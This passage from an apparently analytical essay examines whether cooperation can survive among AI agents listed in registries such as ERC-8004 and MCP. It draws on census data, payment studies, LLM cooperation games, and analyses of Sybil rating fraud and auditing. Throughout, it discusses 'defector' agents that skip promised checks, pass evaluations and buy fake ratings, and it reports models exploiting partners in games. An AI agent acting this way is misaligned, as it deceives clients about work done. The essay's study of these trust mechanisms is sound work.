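The models assume a population of working agents, each with partners and a strategy. Many registry entries lead to no working agent at all.

### Registrations on three blockchains

ERC-8004 came into use on Ethereum in January 2026 and on other blockchains soon afterwards. Because every registration is public, researchers can count all of them rather than a sample. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected the 173,473 registrations made by 13 May 2026 on the three busiest chains and tried to fetch each one's description file.

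| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No address given for a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |

The third row comes to about 12,000 agents, or 7 per cent of all registrations. Clients may be able to use fewer than that, because the count covers services that a file declares, and a declared service may not respond. The paper's abstract nevertheless calls the service endpoints "live". On BNB Smart Chain, about four in five registrations had a valid file that listed no service.

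The ownership figures count wallets, which may not correspond to operators. Some platforms register agents on behalf of customers. Nookplot, for example, received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. An operator can also spread its agents over many wallets, so the even ownership on BNB Smart Chain does not prove that many independent parties are active there. Two templates account for 85 per cent of the agents with usable descriptions on that chain, which suggests that there are not many. Across the three chains, the 98,702 agents with usable descriptions had only 14,530 different texts between them. When a careful agent uses the same template as a careless one, its card gives it no advantage.

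Early registrations contained even less. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) examined the first 10,000, which were all made within less than eight hours and were held by 394 wallets. Only 2,144 gave an address for a file, and Liu could retrieve and read 72 files. Registrations from a launch-day rush are a poor guide to later ones, and the total has kept growing quickly. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities on 26 chains in early August, of which 20,922 listed an MCP service. On BNB Smart Chain alone, the number of identities had risen from about 90,000 to 238,000 in less than three months.

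A complete count has no sampling error, but it covers only what operators put on the chain. The agents work off the chain, which holds no record of how well they perform. The ratings in ERC-8004's reputation registry aren't a reliable substitute, because anyone can fabricate one for a few cents or less.

### Servers that do not start

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) tested whether listed programs work by trying to start 400 randomly chosen MCP servers once each, without repairing anything or supplying credentials. Of these, 195 (48.8 per cent) answered the opening message that every MCP server should be able to answer. Another 150 failed before answering it, 53 needed credentials, and 2 were no longer available.

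The sample of 400 servers gives a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is how well the sample represents the registry. Afsar drew it from 7,258 servers that run on the user's computer and come from npm, a large store of JavaScript packages. These made up about 30 per cent of the 24,135 servers in the registry on 22 August 2026. The sample excluded servers that publishers host remotely, which make up about half of the registry. The sampled servers that needed credentials may work for their customers, and a second attempt might have started a few of the others that failed.

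Afsar ran the same test on 24 well-known servers chosen by hand, and 16 (67 per cent) answered, a larger share than in the random draw. A study of the tools people already use will therefore miss many of the dead entries that a searching agent could come across.

An answer to the opening message shows only that a server runs. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) reports a stricter test of servers on Smithery, another MCP directory. In February 2025, early in the ecosystem's development, 627 of 1,520 servers accepted a connection without special keys or purchases, and 416 had at least one tool that returned sensible data. A language model judged whether each result was real, free of errors and consistent with the tool's description, which is a test that a capable defector would pass.

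### Agent cards on company websites

A2A has no central registry, so Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, looked for cards at the addresses where publishers should put them. Lane searched every web host named in APIs.io, a catalogue of companies that offer programming interfaces. In July 2026, 20,185 hosts responded and 65 providers served a card. Ten cards passed every structural check for version 1.0, 14 had minor faults, and 41 broke a basic rule of the format. Fifteen cards were at an old address that a current A2A client would not check.

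This survey shows that established interface providers rarely publish cards. It doesn't show how many A2A agents exist, because Lane checked only companies in the catalogue, and some companies may share cards privately with their partners. The structural check also doesn't test whether agents have the skills their cards list. Several of the ten conforming cards pointed to or described MCP servers. Lane concludes that publishers want a standard way to announce what they offer and care less about A2A itself.

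### Descriptions that rarely change

A description may become false within a month of being written. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 copies of the official MCP registry taken between 30 April and 28 July 2026. Within 30 days, 3.3 per cent of descriptions changed, and 12 per cent of entries changed in some way. Among the entries that Bharti could follow for long enough, three quarters never changed, while the most active 5 per cent produced 61 per cent of all changes. The average daily rate therefore overstates how many entries change in a month. About 1.5 per cent of entries changed per day, which would come to 36 per cent in a month if every change affected a different server.

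These figures measure how long the text stays the same, but a publisher can change the program without changing the text. They also cover only the registry's own description, which is limited to 100 characters. The longer descriptions that a language model reads when it chooses a tool come from the servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports an August 2026 census of 21,643 servers and 72,606 published versions, in which no registry record contained a tool definition. Someone who studies only the registry therefore misses most of the advertising that models respond to.

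### Who pays whom

The registries keep no public record of which agents call one another. An MCP client reads an entry and then connects directly to the server. Payments are easier to trace. x402 is a protocol that lets an agent pay for each request in USDC, a digital token worth one US dollar. A company called a facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain and pays the network fee.

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. A raw payment count could mean very little, because extra payments cost operators almost nothing and some public rankings reward high counts. The paper traced where each wallet's money had come from and found that 21 per cent of payments went from a wallet to itself or circulated inside a closed group. Another 64 per cent stayed within a group of wallets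 linked by common funding or matching addresses. Some of those groups may be legitimate companies moving money between their own accounts, but their payments are not purchases from strangers. The remaining 15 per cent of payments reached someone outside any identified group.

The payments formed separate stars, each with many payers around one recipient. The 40 largest recipients shared hardly any payers, and recipients almost never sent money to those who had paid them. Payers and recipients were mostly different addresses, although about 13 per cent of addresses had both paid and received.

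In a later 30-day period, Jin and colleagues counted 11.6 million payments on Base, from 16,892 buyer addresses to 84,314 seller addresses. They did not filter out operators paying themselves, so these addresses may belong to far fewer parties.

### Benefit and cost in a paid market

Jin and colleagues recorded an average payment of 5.5 cents. If an agent pays that for an exchange rate and can compare the answer with another source, the supplier can save little effort by shirking, so c is close to zero.

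The term c stands for effort that a client can neither check nor enforce, and payment alone does not secure it. *A402* (2026) points out that facilitators submit payments without verifying that anyone has done the work. Suppliers can lose too, as Jin and colleagues found software faults in which a program delivered its work but the payment never went through.

The price of a job puts a loose upper limit on c. A supplier that runs every check and still breaks even cannot spend more on the checks than the client pays, so c is at most 5 cents on a 5-cent job. The benefit b can exceed the price. If a check costs 1 cent and saves the client 50 cents on average, b/c is 50. That would meet the static threshold for agents with 20 partners, and would meet the advertising threshold as long as defectors advertised less than 98 per cent as strongly as cooperators. The ratio does not apply to a simple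 lookup with nothing to skip. Nobody has published estimates of b and c for the services in a real registry.

A more serious problem is that benefits flow differently than in the donation game, where a cooperator does well because its partners help it in return. A supplier at the centre of a star helps its clients and gets money from them whether or not they cooperate with anyone, so it gains nothing from the extra cooperating neighbour that makes network reciprocity work. The condition b/c > k therefore does not apply to a network of pure buyers and pure sellers, however few clients each supplier has.

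The advertising threshold survives in a changed form. Let v be what a supplier earns on a job before it pays for the checks. A careless supplier keeps v and a careful one keeps v − c. If the number of clients is proportional to advertising intensity, the careful supplier earns more in total when R_C(v − c) exceeds R_D v, or

v/c > R_C/(R_C − R_D).

This is an inference from the model, not a published result, and it assumes that both suppliers charge the same price and keep their clients equally long. Here the supplier's earnings replace the client's benefit, so a check that saves the client a great deal may still disappear from the market if the supplier earns little on each job. If v = 3 and c = 1, careful suppliers have to advertise more than 1.5 times as strongly as careless ones, as in the donation game. If price competition pushes v down to 1.2, they have to advertise more than six times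 as strongly.

In one respect, paid work is easier for cooperators. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and threefold advertising, they need an initial share of 25 per cent because they depend on one another's help. Paying clients are worth the same to a careful supplier whatever other suppliers do, so if the condition holds, careful suppliers do better even when they are rare.

### Partners, not listings

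An agent's degree is the number of partners it works with, not the number of listings it could search. Ling and colleagues' payment network has 536,690 addresses and 718,668 links, or about 2.7 partners per address. Comparing this average with b/c would be a mistake. A typical payer has one or two partners while a large recipient has thousands, and such hubs make the average a poor guide to the threshold. Many of the links also join wallets that seem to belong to the same operator, who would gain nothing by cheating between them.

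The Pilot Protocol, a network over which agents exchange encrypted messages, comes closer to the models because both agents must accept a link. Calin (2026), in *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks*, counted 626 agents with an average of 5.0 partners each and a maximum of 39. If these were the kind of links the models describe, b/c would have to at least exceed 5. But a link on this network only gives permission to communicate, and Calin, whose company runs the network, could not see whether linked agents ever did anything for each other. Many links joined agents that had registered one after another, and an installation script could have created these as easily as agents choosing partners.

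No one has published how many agents one agent's conduct affects in MCP or A2A. The companies that run popular clients could count this from their own logs.

### What counts as copying

The thresholds also depend on how behavior spreads. A developer who reuses a successful agent's code comes closest to the imitation in the models. When a client moves to a better supplier, only a link changes, unless operators then shut down the agents that lose clients or run more copies of those that gain them. Retraining an agent on the results of its own work resembles learning from one's own payoff, and the static threshold does not hold for that kind of learning.

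Registries contain many duplicate listings, but the duplicated agents are not necessarily successful. Sellers who accept x402 payments can list their services in a catalogue run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings there for services on Base, and two recipients accounted for 77 per cent of them. Together they had earned about $2,234. Their operators generated thousands of near-identical listings because listing was cheap, and would have done so whether or not earlier listings had brought in customers. In evolutionary models, by contrast, higher earnings lead to more copies.

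Among the MCP servers that Afsar could start, no tool description closely matched one by another author. Developers could still have copied code and rewritten the descriptions, and Afsar cites a study by Kim and colleagues that found widespread copying of code between MCP projects. The code determines whether an agent runs its checks, so cooperation or defection could spread through copied code without showing in the descriptions.

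Shared coding tools could also spread habits across servers. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, found signs of AI assistance in 62 per cent of the MCP servers created in February 2026, up from 6 per cent in January 2025. If one coding model tends to leave out a certain check, many unrelated servers may lack it, whatever their owners earn.

There is some evidence that operators respond to their own costs. On 1 January 2026, the largest x402 facilitator began to charge for each payment, and the number of payments began its longest steep fall. Ling and colleagues caution that some large operators were winding down at about the same time. Even if the fee caused the fall, operators were reacting to a price, not imitating a neighbour. Nobody has measured whether agents that earn more get copied more, or who copies them, so we cannot tell whether a registry is closer to death-birth updating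 or to pairwise comparison.

### Links, programs and newcomers

The advertising threshold holds only if links change much faster than conduct. At first sight, the records support this condition. In Ling and colleagues' data, 73 per cent of payers were active on only one day. Those who paid advertised services with no visible tie to an operator stayed longer, but their median period of activity was only 16 days. A payer's links cannot outlast its activity, although the same client may return with a new wallet. Registry text changes far more slowly. Only 3.3 per cent of MCP descriptions changed in a month, and on ERC-8004, at most about 3 per cent of agents on any of the three chains had an owner who updated anything more than a day after registration.

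But registry text is a poor proxy for behavior. The 21,643 servers in the August census averaged 3.4 published versions each, and any new version might add or remove a check. A publisher who hosts a server remotely can replace the program, or the language model behind it, without publishing a new version. No study has compared how long clients stay with a supplier with how long the supplier's behavior stays the same.

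New arrivals are even harder to fit into the models, which assume a population of constant size. Afsar reports that the MCP Registry grew from 16,548 servers to 24,135 between 14 July and 22 August 2026. If 60 per cent of the original servers were cooperators but only 40 per cent of the newcomers were, the overall share of cooperators would have fallen to 54 per cent in those 39 days, even if no server had changed its conduct and no defector had earned more than a cooperator. In a registry that grows this fast, the kind of agent that joins may affect the share of cooperators more than selection among existing agents does.

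### Does a better description bring more work?

In experiments, better descriptions make language models more likely to choose a server. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, checked the tool descriptions of 10,831 MCP servers for flaws. They found that 3,449 servers gave a wrong meaning for an input and 3,093 did not say what a tool returns. They then had language models choose among servers that did the same job. The models chose a server whose description met the study's quality standard 72 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from an even split. If the other choices were spread evenly over four rivals, the models chose the server with the better description about 10 times as often as each rival. That is close to the effect of promotional edits in earlier experiments, although Wang and colleagues' standard rewards accuracy and completeness.

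Stein estimated actual use from download counts, which were available for 42,498 of 177,436 tools. A developer can download a package and never call it, and a remote server needs no download, so these counts only roughly indicate how often agents use a tool. Matching Wang and colleagues' quality labels with Stein's download counts could still show whether well-described servers are downloaded more. Even a strong correlation would not establish whether the descriptions attracted users or whether good developers simply write better descriptions.

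The payment data allow a cruder comparison between how often a seller advertises and how much it earns. The 25,163 listings in the x402 catalogue led to 811 recipients, of which 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned $10 or more. The six recipients that had earned more than $100,000 each had 58 listings or fewer, and no recipient with at least 100 listings had earned that much. But the largest earners were mostly hubs for money that circulated within one group of wallets, so their earnings are weak evidence of what attracts customers. The number of listings also doesn't measure their quality.

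Agents on the Pilot Protocol can list their capabilities, but at least three of the ten agents with the most links, including the top one, listed none. Across the network, 42 per cent of agents listed none, so the well-connected ones do not stand out, though ten agents are too few to support a firm conclusion.

None of these studies can compare R_C with R_D, because none of them identified which agents cooperate. Nobody has published a direct test. In such a test, researchers would hire many listed agents, plant errors that a promised check should catch, and see whether the agents that caught them had more persuasive cards than the agents that did not.

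## Can reputation or verification make advertising favour cooperators?

An agent's record comes from other parties rather than from the publisher who writes its card. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review of research on people, defines reputation as shared information about an individual's qualities, including cooperativeness, and notes that it can determine access to partners. In a registry, a bad record could deter new clients from hiring a defector and make existing clients leave sooner. Either effect would give cooperators more partners without extra advertising.

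The advertising model contains no records, but one is easy to add. Suppose a searcher that comes upon a defector looks at its record, turns it down with probability h, and then searches again. The defector's intensity falls in effect from R_D to (1 − h)R_D, so the threshold becomes

b/c > R_C/(R_C − (1 − h)R_D).

This is an inference from the model, not a published result. With b = 3 and c = 1, it requires the following.

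| Defectors' advertising compared with cooperators' | Searchers that the record must turn away (h) |
|---|---|
| Equal | more than 33% |
| Twice as strong | more than 67% |
| 12 times as strong, the advantage of an edited description with GPT-4.1 | more than 94% |

If cooperators and defectors advertise equally, cooperation cannot succeed without records at any benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c). With records, it can succeed if a little over a third of the searchers that find a defector turn it down. Records can also count against cooperators, because they can show honest mistakes. If those mistakes lead a fifth of searchers to turn down a cooperator, 47 per cent of those that find a defector must turn it down for cooperation to succeed.

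A record also pools what separate clients find out. Suppose an agent skips the checks on every job, and each client has a 2.5 per cent chance of discovering this. The chance that at least one client has found out is 40 per cent after 20 jobs and 92 per cent after 100. A client that finds out still has to report it, which is itself a small act of cooperation, because reporting takes effort and helps only other clients. The record also helps only if a defector cannot easily register again under a new name.

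### Partner choice among people

In most laboratory experiments, the experimenter keeps the record of players' past choices, so it is truthful and costs the players nothing. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) found that cooperation stayed high when players could change partners often. Players tended to break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators. *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation* (Fehl, van der Post and Semmann, 2011) let players break links after each interaction. They mostly dropped defectors, which left clusters of mostly cooperators.

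Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2015) varied how many of a player's past actions the others could see. *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* (Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini, 2016) compares the results with those of similar experiments. When players saw no past actions, cooperation fell from 50 to 20 per cent, even though they could still cut and form links. When they saw the last three or five actions, it held at 50 to 60 per cent, with no significant difference between the two. Cuesta and colleagues also found that a longer record made cooperators' links last longer. Longer-lasting links can give cooperators more reason to advertise than defectors have.

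In an experiment by Gallo and Yan, cooperation stayed at 50 to 60 per cent when players could see everyone's last five actions, but at about 30 per cent when they could see only those of their direct neighbours. A client's private experience is like this narrower view, whereas a public registry of ratings is meant to provide the wider one. Cooperation was also lower when players had to pay to see a candidate's last action. It ended between 40 and 60 per cent, while it could reach 80 to 90 per cent when the information was free.

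Researchers disagree about whether people need any record of past behaviour to cooperate. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, by Melamed, Harrell and Simpson, reports an experiment with 2,675 participants in which cooperation seemed to arise from changes of partner alone. A published comment, *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks* (2018), objects that only Cuesta and colleagues tested a condition with no information, where cooperation declined rapidly. The objection implies that players in the larger experiment still knew something about their partners. The comment also concedes that once some record exists, more of it does not especially promote cooperation.

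### Paying for a better record

Antonioni and colleagues then tested what happens when players can falsify the record. Students played 30 rounds in groups of 20, each starting with four partners. The payoffs were the same as in the experiment with 1,229 Spanish students, so a defector earned 10 from each cooperating partner. In each round, players chose one action for all their partners. They could then drop a partner and offer a link to a random stranger, seeing only a count of how often that person had cooperated in the last five rounds. For 60 students, this count was always true. The other 80 knew that anyone could raise their own count for one round, losing 4 points for each act of cooperation they added.

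Cooperation was much the same in both settings, but the players who could buy a better record split into two types. About 60 per cent rarely bought anything. The rest, whom Antonioni and colleagues call cheaters, cooperated less and bought regularly, typically raising a true count of 0 or 1 to about 3. Their visible counts were then statistically indistinguishable from those of honest players. The false records helped them keep partners and gain new ones, and they earned more than honest players even after paying for the records.

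Cheaters earned about as much as players did when all counts were true, so the honest players bore the loss. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.27 to 0.37. (Total earnings were lower when counts could be false, although the difference was significant only when the analysis included each group's second game.)

Only players who wanted to look better than they were paid for a false count. Signalling theory calls for this kind of cost, but 4 points per unit was too little, because raising a count from 1 to 3 cost 8 points a round and one extra cooperating partner was worth 10 to a defector. In a trial session the price was 9 points per unit, so the same increase cost 18, and very few players paid. This fits Mittal's condition that a dishonest agent must lose more from a false claim than it gains.

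Cooperation may have survived in this experiment because players never saw what their neighbours earned, so they could not tell that cheaters earned more and copy them. Operators of registered agents might well notice, and those who copied the highest earners would be copying cheaters. *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment* (Lozano, Antonioni and colleagues, 2018) simulated larger groups over 100 rounds and found a similar pattern, but its agents did not copy one another's strategies either.

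Unreliable records can also reduce cooperation directly. *Cooperation and punishment mechanisms in uncertain and dynamic networks* (2022) reports that players who were unsure of others' reputations became more lenient about whom they dropped and whom they linked to. Cooperators then separated less cleanly from defectors, and cooperation fell. Antonioni and colleagues did not find this leniency, as their players cut links about 20 per cent of the time whether or not counts could be false. But even the true counts hid the order of a player's actions, so no record in that experiment was fully reliable.

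### Four mechanisms for language models

Language models respond to records less reliably than people do. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared reputation with three other mechanisms for supporting cooperation. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four games, one of them a prisoner's dilemma with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2. They instructed each model to maximise its own points. Without any mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

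- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and can see their last three rounds. After each round there is an 80 per cent chance of another.
- **Reputation.** Each player meets a new partner every round and sees what happened in that partner's last three rounds. A longer version adds the histories of the partner's own past partners.
- **Mediation.** Players may hand their decision to a mediator whose plan they know in advance. For example, it might cooperate on their behalf if everyone has delegated, and defect otherwise.
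- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. The table gives payoffs, not rates of cooperation, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that scored well gradually replaced those that scored badly.

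| Mechanism | Average payoff | Payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer version | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation did worst of the four mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues could not run the selection step for it, because a model's score under reputation depends on a changing mix of partners. The most important question for a registry is therefore still open, namely whether selection would raise cooperation under reputation as it did under the other mechanisms.

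Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among rational players, so the models' behaviour explains more of the poor result than the theory does. The models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had just defected, as one would hope. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history yet, so a good record did very little to help an agent. The longer version, which gave players more information, did less well than the short one, and in the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when players could see fewer past rounds.

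The success of contracts in *CoopEval* may not carry over to registries. Payments there depend on what each player did, which the game reveals perfectly. A supplier's guarantee is the same kind of contract, but it pays out only if somebody discovers that a check is missing.

### Gossip and public scores

A design based on gossip gave better results. In the main experiment of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), language models play a donation game in which no two agents meet twice. One agent decides whether to help the other, and the recipient then broadcasts a written message about the donor in one of five graded tones. Every agent can read all the messages.

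Agents alternate between giving and receiving. A donor that refuses to help saves c now but stands to lose b in the next round if others believe the bad report and refuse in turn. Suppose an agent values the next round at γ times the current one. Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation can be stable if γ is at least c/b and no agent knows when the game will end. With b = 3 and c = 1, γ must be at least one third. Without public messages, universal defection is the only stable outcome among self-interested agents. It remains stable with messages, so gossip makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

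In the experiments without gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never cooperated, while GPT-4o mini cooperated 36 per cent of the time. Gossip consistently raised cooperation across the eight models tested. The agents gradually stopped helping persistent defectors and used their own experience to discount untruthful messages. Labels that marked a donor only as good or bad could not fully replace the written messages.

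Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) found in *SODE* that even a bare score can favour cooperators. They paired five small open-weight models with strangers in a one-round prisoner's dilemma and showed each model the stranger's public score with a short history. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring partners than with low-scoring ones, and the gap for ordinary instruction-tuned models was 37 points. Reasoning models also cooperated 12 points more often when told that their choice would go on their own public record. When told that it would not, they sometimes exploited a partner with a perfect score more than one with a slightly lower score.

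These gaps allow a rough estimate of what a good record is worth. An agent that keeps its record good gives up c per job and gains b times the gap in how often others help it. Cooperating therefore leaves the agent better off if b/c exceeds 1 divided by the gap, which is 1.9 for the reasoning models and 2.7 for the others. The estimate assumes that the same gaps would hold in the donation game and that an agent's score depends only on its conduct.

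One likely reason reputation did so much worse in *CoopEval* is that a list of recent actions does not show whether a defection was exploitation or a justified refusal to help a defector. The longer version of the record included the information needed to tell them apart, but the models seem not to have managed to use it. A written message can include a judgement of the action as well as the action itself. Jung and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing the records for their test, so no agent had damaged its own score by punishing another.

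The populations may matter too. *CoopEval* mixed six models, several of which often defected in the first round of the harder games, before any player had a history. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few such players could undermine cooperation across the whole group. Zhu and colleagues also had each agent review its experience after every round and consider how to maximise its long-term payoff.

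In *CoopEval*, *SODE* and the gossip donation game, agents could not choose their partners. A defector with a bad record could therefore lose help but not partners, and the advertising threshold depends on defectors losing partners. The gossip game also allowed only agents that had dealt with the donor to report on it, whereas open registries have no such rule.

### Ratings in a deployed registry

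On ERC-8004, any account can rate an agent without having hired it, except the accounts of the agent's owner and authorised operators. An owner can get around this restriction by opening another account. Xiong and colleagues, who found that few registrations lead to a working service, also examined the 155,300 ratings on the same three chains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
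| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Sybil identities are accounts that one party runs while posing as many. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts received their first funds from the same source. Shared funding does not prove that one party runs the accounts, because unrelated customers of one exchange could also look connected. However, accounts in the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, giving the same scores with the same labels, which supports the suspicion. The last row counts agents left with no ratings after the researchers removed those from flagged reviewers.

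One false rating is usually enough to change an agent's average score to whatever the rater wants, because the registry summarises ratings as a plain average and accepts almost any number as a score. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of (n + 1)t − nm moves the average to t. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Even if the registry capped scores at 100, one more perfect rating would lift the median agent past 90. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments that the researchers could trace to it, which is 259 times what such a rating costs.

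The honest ratings are also hard to use. Some reviewers score from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100 under the same label, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars. Between 98.7 and 100 per cent of ratings, depending on the chain, came with no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment x402 relies on.

In the advertising model, cheap false ratings push h towards zero, because a defector can use them to hide its bad record. They can also make searchers reject cooperators. On BNB Smart Chain, 154 agents had ratings from both flagged and unflagged reviewers, and the flagged reviewers' ratings lowered the typical agent's score by 9 points. A rating that anyone can fabricate for half a cent is close to cheap talk, even though it appears to come from someone other than the agent's owner.

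### Making false ratings expensive

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a payment or to a task that somebody has attested. This would exclude the great majority of current ratings. But a payment shows only that money moved, and an operator can pay its own agent from a second account and get the money back. Much of the x402 traffic on Base already circulates among linked accounts. Payment-backed ratings would therefore deter fraud only if each payment cost the operator money it could not recover. For this reason, Xiong and colleagues also suggest that reviewers put down a deposit, which they would lose if a dispute showed the rating to be false, or that influencing a score cost more when more value is at stake.

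They also recommend replacing the average with a median, which no single extreme rating can move far, and limiting how much any reviewer or group of commonly funded reviewers can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median alone would not help much at present, because an agent on Base has only about four ratings on average. Five false ratings, costing just over one cent in total, would control that agent's median. The limit on groups would help more, but operators can respond by hiding where their accounts' money comes from.

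*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits what clients can lose without trying to detect false identities. Agents form trust links with one another, each with a limit, and a client can pay a supplier only through a chain of links with enough unused capacity. Suppose honest agents have two trust links to a fraudster, each with a limit of 10. The fraudster can create thousands of identities that vouch for one another without limit, but every payment from an honest client still has to pass through those two links, so honest clients can have no more than 20 at risk at any time.

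A payment reserves capacity along its route, which becomes available again if the client is satisfied and is permanently lost if the client complains. Complaints therefore close off a defector's routes to new clients, much as a bad record would. A malicious buyer could also use false complaints to drain trust between honest agents. To guard against this, the protocol requires the buyer to have paid honest suppliers first and limits the damage in proportion to those payments. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, clients' exposure stayed within the limit.

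With this protection, admitting a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21, while the average x402 payment that Jin and colleagues recorded was $0.055. For most small jobs, the fee would roughly equal or exceed the price of the work. The system also needs a set of trusted agents to start from, and a new supplier pays one of them for its first link, so a registry that used it would be less open than ERC-8004 is now. The system responds only to complaints, so a capable defector keeps its capacity if its clients never notice the missing checks.

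### Identity, capability and conduct

A signature on an agent card verifies identity. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry with three levels of identity verification. At the basic level, a client verifies certificates for the connection and for the agent's registered identity. The next level adds a public log, which makes silent changes visible, and the highest ties the certificate to the agent's domain name. An agent that passes all three is the registered one, but it could still skip every check it promised to run.

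Verified identity is still useful, because a record is of little use without it. Escaping a record is harder for a defector that needs a new certificate and a new domain for each fresh start than for one that needs only a new account. The added difficulty depends on what the registry requires before it issues an identity, and stricter requirements also keep out honest newcomers.

Benchmarks and trial tasks verify capability, but a capable defector can pass them and still skip the checks for paying clients.

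Verifying conduct requires examining the jobs themselves. ERC-8004's validation registry would let third parties do this. A validator could repeat the work, with its own deposit at risk if it reports falsely. The agent could also supply a cryptographic proof that a certain computation took place, or evidence from secure hardware of which program ran. Xiong and colleagues found no such registry in use on any of the three chains by May 2026.

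Validators would need to repeat only a sample of jobs. Suppose a supplier saves 1 per job by skipping the checks but loses a deposit of 20 if an audit catches it. If an audit always detects the omission, auditing slightly more than 5 per cent of jobs makes skipping the checks unprofitable. If repeating the checks also costs the auditor 1, auditing 10 per cent of jobs adds only 0.1 to the average cost of a job. The supplier must not know which jobs the auditor will pick, and the auditor must be independent of the supplier. Such audits meet the condition for honest advertising because they make each client more costly to a defector than to a cooperator. They work best for steps that can be specified exactly, such as looking up a company number. It is much harder to check whether a language model exercised careful judgement.

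Models differ in conduct as well as capability. Without any mechanism, GPT-4o cooperated about half of the time in three of the four games that Tewolde and colleagues used, while the other five models almost always defected. A client that knew which model an agent ran on would therefore have some evidence of its conduct before hiring it. However, these rates come from simple games, and an operator's instructions could raise or lower them. A2A also treats the model behind a card as opaque, so clients cannot check a publisher's claim to use a reputable one. Hardware evidence of which model is running could verify that claim. The evidence would have to accompany each job, because a publisher could otherwise pass the check with one model and serve its clients with another.
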